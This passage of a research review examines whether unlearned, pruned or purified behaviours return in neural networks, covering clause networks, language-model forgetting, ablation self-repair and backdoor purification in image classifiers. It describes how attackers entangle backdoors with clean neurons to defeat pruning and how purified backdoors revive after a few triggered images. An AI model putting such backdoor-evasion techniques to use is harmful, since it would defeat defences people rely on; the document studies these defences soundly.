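The figure of 37 must be a median over only the runs that recovered, since more than half did not. Even so, many networks regained a clause that was absent from their new training data. This also happens in language models, where *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) and *BLUR* (2025) call it benign relearning.

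Kodama and colleagues did not include a control network that had never learned the target clause, but the distilled networks come close. They started from random weights and never trained on examples of the clause. They needed 17 epochs to learn it, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task vector subtraction, so networks treated with either of those methods had a modest head start. The true head start may be larger, because the distilled networks could have learned something about the clause from the original network's probabilities. For example, the original network may have given slightly higher probabilities to inputs with three of the clause's four variables. A cleaner control would be a network trained on the correct answers to a formula that never contained the clause.

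The distilled networks did not recover on the full data, which is odd because that data contained the target. The researchers suggest that the new encoding could not easily accommodate another clause. Sixty epochs may also have been too few. If a quarter of the positive examples satisfied the target, the network would need 68 epochs to train on as many of them as in 17 epochs on the target alone.

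The recovery measure is also weak because it uses only the true positive rate, which would be 100% for a network that output yes for every input. Kodama and colleagues measured false positives too, but did not include them in their definition of recovery. They describe the data for relearning the target as containing only inputs that satisfy it. If the training included no counterexamples, a network could reach 80% partly by becoming more likely to output yes for any input. The distilled networks did not do this when trained on the other clauses, but they had just learned those clauses and may have had little left to correct.

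### Whether the weights retrace their path

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery through other clauses. The erasure may have been so shallow that almost any small change would undo it, or the new training may have pushed the weights back toward their original values.

To decide between them, the researchers took the weights from one clause's variables to one neuron, which form a list of four numbers for a four-variable clause. Let *d*₀ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and let *d* be the change during recovery training. They calculated the fraction of *d* that lies parallel to *d*₀:

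|*d* · *d*₀| / (‖*d*‖ ‖*d*₀‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between the two changes. In four dimensions, the angle φ between a random direction and a fixed line has a probability density proportional to sin²φ, so the average of |cos φ| expected by chance is (1/3)/(π/4) = 4/(3π), or about 0.42. For eight variables, the chance value is 0.29.

After task vector erasure and training on other clauses, the average fraction for the target was 0.99 in negative neurons and 1.00 in positive ones. After gradient ascent, it was 0.98 and 0.99, respectively. The researchers conclude that recovery reverses the erasure and that random drift cannot explain it.

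However, the measure has no sign, so it would also be 1 if the weights moved further from their original values. The return of the clause makes it more likely that the weights moved back, but the reported fractions do not prove it. The researchers also report how far the weights moved during recovery but not during erasure, so it is unclear how far back they went.

A value near 1 may also be less surprising than the comparison with 0.42 suggests. The gradient for the weight from a variable to a neuron is the variable's value times an error term shared by all the neuron's incoming weights. When an input satisfies the target clause, all the clause's variables equal 1, so a training step changes their weights by the same amount, and erasure moves them along the line (1, 1, 1, 1). The target's variables still appear during training on other clauses, because every input contains some extra true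 variables. If each appears about equally often, their weights again change by similar amounts. Recovery would then follow the same line as erasure even if the network had retained no trace of the target clause.

The results partly fit this explanation. The weights of the kept clauses, which the researchers were not trying to erase, also had fractions between 0.96 and 0.99. When clauses share variables, some variables appear more often than others, so the changes should become less equal. In such formulas, the fraction for kept clauses did fall to about 0.8 after gradient ascent. But the fraction for the target clause stayed at 0.98, which equal changes alone would explain only if the target shared few of its variables with other clauses. A signed version of the measure, also applied to networks that never learned the target clause, would help test the explanation.

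### Whether sharing brings the clause back

Kodama and colleagues propose that the target clause returns because its encoding shares some features with those of the other clauses. Training on the other clauses would restore the shared features and the target with them.

The backward movement was about equally strong in formulas with and without shared variables, which suggests that shared variables are not the cause. After task vector erasure and training on other clauses, the average length of the movement in the target's weights was 0.18 to 0.19 without shared variables and 0.19 with them, and the parallel fraction was at least 0.99 in both cases.

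Erased clauses recovered faster when they shared variables with other clauses. After gradient ascent, the median recovery time when training on other clauses fell from 37 epochs to 25, and the share of runs that did not recover fell from 54% to 17%. Recovery time when training on the target barely changed, from 7 epochs to 6, so the shared variables probably helped. The task vector results are harder to interpret. Recovery time fell from 14 epochs to 6 when training on other clauses, but it also fell from 10 to 5 when training on the target. The erasure also turned the weights less when variables were shared, so it may have been easier to undo.

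Clauses that share no variables may still share neurons. Suppose gradient ascent lowers the output weight of a neuron used by both the target and a kept clause. The network may still answer yes to the kept clause, because that clause also uses other neurons, but its score will be lower. Training on the kept clause would then raise the shared output weight again, which would also raise the target's score. The direction test could not detect this, because it covers only the weights from a clause's variables to the hidden neurons, not the neurons' offsets or output weights.

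If shared neurons cause the erased clause to return, training on a clause that shares many neurons with it should restore it sooner than training on a clause that shares few. The networks are small enough to test this, but Kodama and colleagues do not report this comparison. The experiment is consistent with the sharing explanation but is not strong evidence for it.

Erased clauses may also return because the network has a single output. In the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, training the kept outputs weakened the removed feature, because that feature only added noise to them. Here every clause should produce the same answer, so training on one can strengthen another.

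### Recovery in early connectionist networks

Connectionists, who used small neural networks as models of memory, found similar effects in the 1980s. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then disrupted what it had learned by training it on five new pairs. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, its performance on the others at first improved almost as much, even when they used only 10 of the 100.

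A network with one output and no hidden layer shows why. Suppose that it has learned the right outputs for two input lists, *a* and *b*, and that forgetting then adds a random vector *g* to its weights. The errors are now *g* · *a* and *g* · *b*. A small training step on *a*, with step size η, changes the weights by −η(*g* · *a*)*a*. The error on *b* therefore changes by −η(*g* · *a*)(*a* · *b*), and the squared error on *b* changes by about

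−2η(*g* · *a*)(*g* · *b*)(*a* · *b*)

If the components of *g* are independent and have variance σ², the average of (*g* · *a*)(*g* · *b*) is σ²(*a* · *b*). The average change in the squared error on *b* is then −2ησ²(*a* · *b*)², so training on *a* reduces this error on average unless *a* and *b* are perpendicular.

Hinton and Plaut calculated that, for random lists of zeros and ones, a training step on one pair improves another pair, on average, by a quarter as much as a step on that other pair itself. These gains add together, so if the network retrains on 50 pairs, each remaining pair initially improves about 94% as fast as the retrained ones (50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25)).

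In this argument, recovery depends on sharing, because *a* · *b* measures how much the two pairs rely on the same weights. In a network with hidden neurons, two clauses with no variable in common can still overlap if they use the same neuron, because they share its offset and output weight. Hinton and Plaut warn that after enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, which would weaken the effect.

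The argument also assumes that forgetting is random. In *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), Stone and Jupp proved for linear networks that relearning part of a set after the weights drift randomly improves performance on the rest more often than not, and almost always in large networks. But in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they proved that relearning one part makes performance on the rest worse on average when forgetting shrinks the weights toward zero.

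Unlearning is different because the developer deliberately raises the error on the target while trying to keep other errors low. In the linear model, if those other errors stayed at exactly zero, further training on everything except the target would not move the weights, and the target could not return. Recovery through kept clauses therefore requires some remaining error on those clauses. The erasures by Kodama and colleagues may have left such error by lowering the scores of kept clauses without changing the network's answers.

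### Recovery through training on something new

Hinton and Plaut retrained their network on material it had previously learned. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) found that training on an entirely new task can also improve imperfect recall of an old one.

Harvey and Stone treat all the weights of a network as one point in a high-dimensional space. Let A be the point at which the network performs the old task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights in a random direction to a point B, a distance *r* from A. Training on the new task then moves them in a straight line from B toward a point C, a distance *d* from A. Harvey and Stone assume that performance on the old task depends only on the distance from A.

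In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions from A to B and from A to C are almost certainly close to perpendicular. After the weights have covered a fraction *t* of the way from B to C, their squared distance from A is then about

(1 − *t*)²*r*² + *t*²*d*²

The squared distance falls at first, because the first term shrinks immediately while the second grows slowly. It reaches its minimum at *t* = *r*²/(*r*² + *d*²) and then rises. At that minimum, it has fallen by half if *d* equals *r*, but by only 1% if *d* is ten times *r*, so recovery can be very likely but tiny.

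Harvey and Stone tested this in 380 runs with the same network design. When training on five other pairs had caused the forgetting, 63% of runs improved on the old task after one epoch of new training, but by the sixth epoch fewer than half were still better than at the start. When random changes to the weights had caused it, 65% improved after the first epoch, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs. The effect was real but much less reliable than predicted from the geometry, which the researchers attribute to their simplified assumptions.

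This mechanism needs no particular overlap between the old and new tasks, except that both use the same weights. It is unlikely to explain the results of Kodama and colleagues on its own. Only a fraction *r*/√(*r*² + *d*²) of the movement from B toward C lies along the path of forgetting, which is 0.71 when *d* equals *r*. A fraction of 0.98 would require *d* to be about a fifth of *r*. The comparison is loose because Kodama and colleagues tested a few weights at a time rather than the whole network.

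### Forgetting that reverses itself

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this older work and studies what it calls spurious forgetting in language models, in which knowledge seems lost but remains stored. The researchers trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for the two groups, such as hometowns and employers, came from separate lists. The researchers then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Its recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though the new training included no facts about A, and then slowly declined.

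Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a simpler network, which stores each fact as a link between a key (the subject) and an answer. All keys have a common part, so a training step on any new fact also moves the hidden activations for every old fact. At first, all the new facts produce the same correction, toward B's list of answers. These corrections add up to a common shift that raises the scores of B's answers for every question. The shift hides the facts about A but mostly preserves the differences between them.

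The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of this length and leaves less for the part specific to each fact. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them too. Further training then reduces the shift, and many of the old facts become readable again.

When the researchers removed normalization or replaced it with a ReLU, the old facts never returned. The clause networks use ReLU neurons, so their recovery probably has a different cause. A common shift could still have hidden the clause, for example if gradient ascent made the network less likely to output yes on any input. Training on other clauses would then reverse the shift directly.

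Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. The model lost old facts and then recovered them when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but it did not recover them when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. The type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training does not undo it. But removing the largest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the lost facts were therefore suppressed rather than erased, even where ordinary training never brought them back. The forgetting in these experiments was a side effect of learning something else, and the researchers did not test whether deliberate unlearning leaves a similar shift.

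## Pruning the neurons for place names in a language model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to remove the concept of place names from three small language models by setting neurons to zero. The models were DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. Before pruning, they trained each model for three epochs to label the names in news text as persons, places, organizations or miscellaneous. Places make up about 30% of the names in the training text, so recognizing them is not a rare behavior in this task.

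To find the relevant neurons, the researchers compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, then ranked the neurons by the absolute difference, largest first. A neuron's saliency is its position in this ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. A neuron can rank high without being specific to places, because the score doesn't account for how strongly the neuron responds to other concepts the model needs.

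The researchers set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero. In DistilBERT, the ranking covers the input embeddings and six layers, each with 768 neurons, so they pruned about 2,700. They then retrained the model on the same task.

### Loss and recovery

The table gives F1 scores for all names, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

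| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons cut | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons cut | DistilGPT2, random half cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In one run, pruning lowered DistilBERT's F1 on place names from 0.959 to 0.049, but after two epochs of training it was back at 0.941. Pruning also removed most of the model's ability to find other names. In single-run figures, the pruned model found 6.7% of place names and 13.1% of all names, so it must have found only about 16% of the other names, compared with about 93% before pruning.

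The speed of the recovery is less surprising given that DistilBERT had originally learned the whole task in three epochs. The retraining data also contained labeled place names, so the model could have learned to label them from scratch. DistilGPT2 ended well above its original score, which means retraining taught it something new as well as repairing the damage.

Lo and colleagues did not compare their pruned models with a control that had never learned place names. A perfect control would be hard to build, because the text used to pretrain these models is full of place names. A partial control would be a copy of the model with the same neurons removed before it was trained on any name labels. If that copy learned the task as quickly as the pruned model relearned it, then the original training on labels did not speed up relearning.

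Later experiments on other networks compare relearning with first-time learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. When trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy sooner than models that had started with English. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on German reduced this advantage most, so the early layers had probably kept traces of German.

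In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned on data that omitted some of its rules. At three levels of the grammar, it relearned the missing rules much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because the network first had to undo its suppression of the missing rules. A behavior can therefore leave traces that speed up its return, but fast recovery in one network does not show that another has kept such traces.

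### Why random pruning did more damage

In DistilGPT2, cutting a random half of the neurons lowered F1 by 0.224, while cutting the half most responsive to place names lowered it by only 0.049. The second cut should have lowered F1 more if the ranking had found the neurons that the task depends on most. Lo and colleagues interpret the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that the fast recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model also had more lost performance to recover.

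The location of the cuts may explain the difference. At most 1% of DistilGPT2's high-ranking neurons were in the input embeddings, so the place-name cut left the embeddings almost intact. A random cut would remove about half of the embedding neurons and disrupt every later layer. In DistilBERT, about 12% of the high-ranking neurons were in the embeddings, so the place-name cut removed roughly 330 of the 768 there. This damage may partly explain DistilBERT's collapse, but DistilBERT had no random baseline to test this against.

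Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* that a ranking can identify important neurons. They used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, specialized for mathematics or code. They ranked neurons in the feed-forward layers by the difference between each neuron's average activation on the target task and on unrelated text, divided by the neuron's standard deviation. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons consistently hurt performance less than removing the same number at random, while removing about 10% from the top of the ranking made performance collapse.

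Siam and colleagues also tested recovery, but after removing the neurons that mattered least to the task. With 35% of them removed, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73.8%. They didn't compare this with a model that had never learned the task either.

### Where the place names returned

Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. They counted a neuron as salient if its saliency was above 0.5, which puts it in the top half of the ranking. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of all salient neurons fell from 22% to 9% after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

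The pruning could have caused some of this shift. It had removed about three quarters of the last layer's neurons, so fewer were available there to take up the concept. Saliency is also a relative measure. Its average over the whole model stays near 0.5 however well the model represents place names, and a layer can rise in the ranking only because neurons elsewhere have dropped to zero. After retraining, the concept had spread into DistilBERT's middle layers, but the neurons with the highest saliency were still in the later layers.

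The evidence for a move to earlier layers is weaker in the other two models. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of the salient neurons rose the most, from 0.8% to 11.2%. The DistilGPT2 figures conflict. The table for place-name pruning lists 26% of the salient neurons in the last layer before pruning and 8% after retraining. The table for random pruning lists 7% and 28%, although the unpruned models should be nearly the same. One table may have its columns reversed. If it is the place-name table, place names moved toward the last layer in DistilGPT2 as well.

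To see which neurons acquired the concept, Lo and colleagues listed the five words that most strongly activated each neuron, once before pruning and again after retraining. They converted the words to Word2Vec vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, and averaged the vectors for each list. The neuron's similarity score is the cosine between the two averages, and they treated a score above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

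In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have high similarity scores. Lo and colleagues suggest that these neurons were "primed" because they already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, it responded to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". They think this neuron carries both its old concept and the relearned one.

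The evidence for priming is mixed. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity scores whether or not they responded to place names. When the researchers removed person names from DistilBERT instead, the average similarity after eight epochs was 0.93 in the embeddings but only 0.21 in layer 4 and 0.04 in layer 6. The layers that responded most to the relearned concept had therefore changed most. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between similarity and relearning.

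A removed behavior can also return to its old location. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), training on corrupted data disrupted a model's mechanism for naming a number greater than an earlier one. After three epochs of training on the correct data, the mechanism formed again in the same attention heads (the units that move information between words). These heads could still be retrained, whereas Lo and colleagues had set whole neurons to zero. Where a behavior returns may therefore depend on how it was removed.

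### Compensation without training

Some behaviors survive an ablation without any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and measured the change in the score, or logit, of the word the model had ranked highest. The score often fell by less than the layer's contribution to it.

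The favored word's score partly recovered after an ablation for two reasons. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. For example, when the researchers ablated layer 18, layer 20 took over part of its role. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the favored word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers called the first effect the Hydra effect, and such compensation is generally known as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues listed superposition among its possible causes but did not test this.

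An experiment on a smaller model, GPT-2 small, shows that ablation can be misleading. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three attention heads that contribute most to this answer. The score margin between the two names, initially 2.57, fell by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

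Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. They therefore ablated the main heads, then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance increased. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. A single ranking made before pruning, like that of Lo and colleagues, could miss such backups.

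The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active and work against the main component all along. They varied the signal from a main component by a factor λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In this range, the contribution of a later component *r* to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

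*E*ᵣ(λ) = *own*ᵣ + γᵣλ

If γᵣ is negative, the component opposes the main signal. Removing that signal changes λ from 1 to 0 and raises the component's contribution by |γᵣ|. This increase occurs only because the component no longer opposes the signal, so it is not a repair.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. A component that switched on only below some threshold would not follow a straight line, so these results are good evidence against an emergency response in these cases. However, they cover only two narrow tasks.

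Components often counteract each other in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, and cancels more when the previous layer adds more. Weakening one layer would therefore also weaken the next layer's correction. This effect cannot be the only cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 repairs itself but does not show this pattern between neighboring layers.

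Self-repair may matter less in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads in six Pythia models on the same name task and compared them where the ablation removed a contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, fully compensated for the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. The heads that normally suppress the correct answer lowered its logit by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest could recover less by easing that suppression. An ablation that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do damage in a large one, at least in this circuit.

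### Redundancy and entanglement

A network is redundant when several of its parts can produce the same behavior, and entangled when one part serves several behaviors. Pruning one part of a redundant network leaves the behavior in place because other parts can still produce it. Pruning more parts can overcome redundancy, but it does more damage to other behaviors when those parts are entangled.

An experimenter can test for redundancy by ablating parts separately and then together, and checking whether the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, as it did for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small. Testing for entanglement requires ablating one part and checking for damage to other behaviors.

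DistilBERT's performance on place names collapsed after pruning and recovered only through further training. No remaining copy of the concept was therefore sufficient for the task, so redundancy cannot explain its return. The results do not show that entanglement caused the return either, because Lo and colleagues found the mixed neurons after relearning. If these neurons now carry both place names and older concepts, pruning place names a second time could do more damage than the first, though the researchers did not test this. A backdoor that returned in shared neurons would carry the same risk if it were pruned again.

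Redundancy and entanglement can also occur together. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes two sets of neurons that store the same fact, so a language model can recall it if either set is active. Each set may also store a different fact of its own. To remove the shared fact, a developer would have to switch off both sets, and the model could then lose the other two facts.

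## Backdoors in image classifiers: removal and return

A backdoor is a rare behavior with a known cause. The experimenter chooses the trigger, adds it to some of the training images, and can later test for the behavior by adding the trigger to any image. The experimenter can also train the same network on the same images without the trigger to get a control that never learned the behavior, which is hard to build for place names. Training this control is easier with image classifiers than with language models, because image classifiers are small enough to train many times.

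Experimenters usually report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the class the attacker chose, called the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the network classifies correctly.

### Pruning neurons that are silent on clean images

If some neurons respond only to the trigger, they will be nearly inactive on clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defense on this. A defender who doesn't know the trigger runs clean images through the network and prunes the least active neurons. Accuracy on clean images barely changes, because those neurons contributed little to it. This removes a simple backdoor, which in such a network is nearly a separable component.

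An attacker can defeat the pruning by deliberately entangling the backdoor with common behaviors, training it into neurons that clean images also activate. One way is to prune the neurons that stay silent on clean images, train the backdoor into the rest, and then put the silent neurons back as decoys.

Pruning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that shares neurons with normal classification, so Liu and colleagues added a second step of fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images. Fine-tuning alone worked just as well against backdoors in shared neurons, but it is weaker against backdoors in neurons that are silent on clean images. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean image also has a gradient of zero on those images, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights.

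The two steps together completely stopped most backdoors with a target class. They were less effective on a traffic-sign network whose trigger could cause any wrong answer, where the attack success rate fell from 99% to 29% for the simple backdoor and from 90% to 37% for the one in shared neurons.

### Rarer backdoors are harder to tune away

Fine-tuning on clean images stops working when the backdoor is rare in training, as Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They varied the poisoning rate, which is the share of training images that carry the trigger, from 20% down to 0.5%, or from 10,000 images to 250. The target class was always the first one, airplanes. They tested four attacks:

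- BadNets puts a small patch on the image.
- Blended mixes a pattern into the whole image.
- SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- Label-Consistent adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

ResNet-18's feature extractor turns each image into 512 activations, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those activations. At poisoning rates of 10% or more (5% for Label-Consistent), retraining only the last layer on clean images brought attack success below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

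At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same treatment achieved nothing. The table gives averages over the four attacks at these two rates.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain the last layer | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Randomize the last layer, then fine-tune the whole network | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Randomize and freeze the last layer, then train the feature extractor | 91.8% | 15.1% |

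The attacks differed widely. Ordinary fine-tuning left BadNets at 99% or more, but it lowered SSBA at the 0.5% rate from 50% to 13%.

### Overlap with the target class

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to entanglement. They argue that a rarer backdoor is more tangled with clean features, which protects it from fine-tuning. Here, triggered images produce activations that overlap with those of the target class. This kind of sharing differs from the one Liu and colleagues studied, which may be why the two results seem to contradict each other.

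Suppose the trigger makes a picture of a cat produce the same 512 activations as a picture of an airplane. The last layer receives only these activations, so any last layer that recognizes the airplane will also label the cat an airplane. Training on clean images does not push the network to change this, because the network already classifies the airplanes correctly. If triggered images instead produce activations in a separate region, a new last layer can give that region a different label and still classify airplanes correctly.

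Complete separation would protect the backdoor too. Let *z* be the activations of a triggered image and φ(*x*) those of a clean image *x*. A training step of size η on the clean images changes the last layer's airplane score for the triggered image by

−η Σₓ *e*(*x*) (φ(*x*) · *z*)

where *e*(*x*) is the predicted probability that *x* is an airplane, minus 1 if it really is one. If *z* is perpendicular to φ(*x*) for every clean image, the score does not change at all, just as silent neurons do not change. Overlap with clean airplanes raises the score, because *e*(*x*) is negative for them. Overlap with other classes lowers it. So clean training of the last layer works best when a triggered cat still produces activations typical of cats, and worst when it produces those of an airplane.

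Min and colleagues support their account with maps made by t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbors together. In the maps for the Blended attack, triggered images are separate from clean airplanes at a 10% poisoning rate but mix with them at 1%. This is suggestive, but the maps cover only one attack at two rates, and t-SNE distorts distances, so groups that mix on the map may still be separable in the original 512 dimensions. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell triggered images from clean airplanes by their activations.

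The last row of the table is their second piece of evidence. If overlap protects the backdoor, forcing the activations to shift should remove it. Training the feature extractor against a random, frozen last layer forces such a shift, and it lowered attack success to 15% and clean accuracy by 2.9 points. But this treatment changes so much of the network that it might remove any behavior missing from the tuning data, entangled or not. It also left one Label-Consistent backdoor with 65% attack success. A map made after the treatment shows triggered images well away from airplanes, but this is little further evidence, because a network that no longer labels these images as airplanes is likely to give them different activations.

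Their comparison with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) offers some independent support for the idea that rarer backdoors share more neurons with clean behavior. ANP removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small harmful changes in their weights. If rarer backdoors do share more neurons, pruning them should lower clean accuracy more. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.4 points at a poisoning rate of 5%, 3.8 points at 1% and 4.3 points at 0.5%. The rise from 1% to 0.5% depends on one network that lost 10 points. On a traffic-sign dataset, the corresponding averages over four attacks were 1.6, 2.4 and 2.5 points.

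The pattern also fits the toy models of superposition, in which a rarer feature gets less capacity of its own, but limited capacity may not be the cause here. The backdoor and the target class lead to the same output, so the network can reuse its airplane features for the backdoor even when it has capacity to spare.

### Feature shift tuning

Freezing a random last layer costs accuracy because the last layer can't adapt to the clean images. The final method of Min and colleagues, feature shift tuning (FST), trains both parts of the network. Let *w*₀ be the original weights of the last layer, written as one long list, and *w* the new ones. FST starts from a random *w* and minimizes

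average loss on clean images + α(*w* · *w*₀), with ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*₀‖

Because the length of *w* is fixed, *w* · *w*₀ depends only on the angle between the new and old weights. The penalty is lowest when the two point in opposite directions. Without the fixed length, training could lower the penalty without limit by making *w* longer. The gradient of the penalty is α*w*₀, so each training step subtracts the same small multiple of the old weights from the new ones.

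As the last layer's weights move away from their old values, the feature extractor has to shift the activations of clean images so that they are still classified correctly. The tuning data contains no triggered images, so nothing keeps their activations aligned with the new airplane weights. This can remove the backdoor even if triggered cats and real airplanes initially produce the same final activations. The trigger and an airplane look different, so earlier layers process them differently, and training can change how the network processes one without changing how it processes the other in the same way.

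Min and colleagues tested FST on CIFAR-10 in 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. They used 1,000 clean images, 2% of the original training data, for ten epochs. Average attack success fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and the worst case was 3.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. The tests included an attack designed to keep triggered images mixed with clean ones. FST lowered its success from 83.0% to 1.4% and reduced accuracy by half a point.

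On the traffic signs, average attack success fell to 0.4% and clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, attack success fell to 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell more, from 85.2% to 79.7%. Entanglement with the target class therefore did not prevent FST from stopping rare backdoors.

### Return after a few triggered images

A low attack success rate can mean that the backdoor is gone or that it is only suppressed. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by retraining networks that had been purified with several methods, including ANP and their own FST. They retrained each CIFAR-10 network for five epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The number of images carrying the trigger was five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for Label-Consistent,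 compared with 2,500 in the original training at a poisoning rate of 5%.

The table shows attack success before and after this retraining, for ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Purified with ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
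| Purified with FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| Purified with the true trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |

Min and colleagues report an average recovery across their settings of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, the two methods that had looked best by attack success alone. Networks with the same design and retraining that never had a backdoor barely learned it, so the purified networks must have kept something that made relearning easier. FST had moved the activations far enough to stop the backdoor without erasing it.

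In this test, even a network that never had the backdoor began to learn it when given ten triggered BadNets images instead of five, so Min and colleagues kept the number low. The results show a large head start over a fresh network, but not how many more images or epochs the fresh network would need to catch up.

### Purification with the true trigger

Min and colleagues produced the networks in the last row of the table with a method they call exact purification. They added the real trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored network for 20 epochs. A real defender seldom knows the trigger, so this method is a control rather than a practical defense.

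In the ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning, exact purification lowered average attack success from 99.1% to 1.3%, and it was only 2.2% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.5%. Exact purification therefore did well on all three tests of a removal, at least as far as average clean accuracy can show.

Exact purification is an important control because it starts from the same backdoored weights as the other methods, so the backdoor initially shares the same neurons and directions with clean behavior. If this sharing made lasting removal impossible, exact purification would have failed too. It succeeded because the training data specified exactly what to remove.

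Fine-tuning on an approximate copy of the trigger did not permanently remove the backdoor. BTI, one of the other methods, reconstructs the trigger by optimization and then fine-tunes on images that carry the reconstruction. This lowered attack success to under 3% in the same four settings, but retraining brought attack success back to between 69% and 100%.

Lasting removal doesn't prove that the backdoor was erased. Exact purification trains the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present, so the network may have learned to strongly counteract a backdoor mechanism that still exists. The retraining test can't settle this, because both the exactly purified networks and those that never had a backdoor stayed close to zero. Retraining both kinds of network on gradually larger numbers of triggered images would show whether one learns the backdoor sooner.

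### Whether rarer backdoors return more strongly

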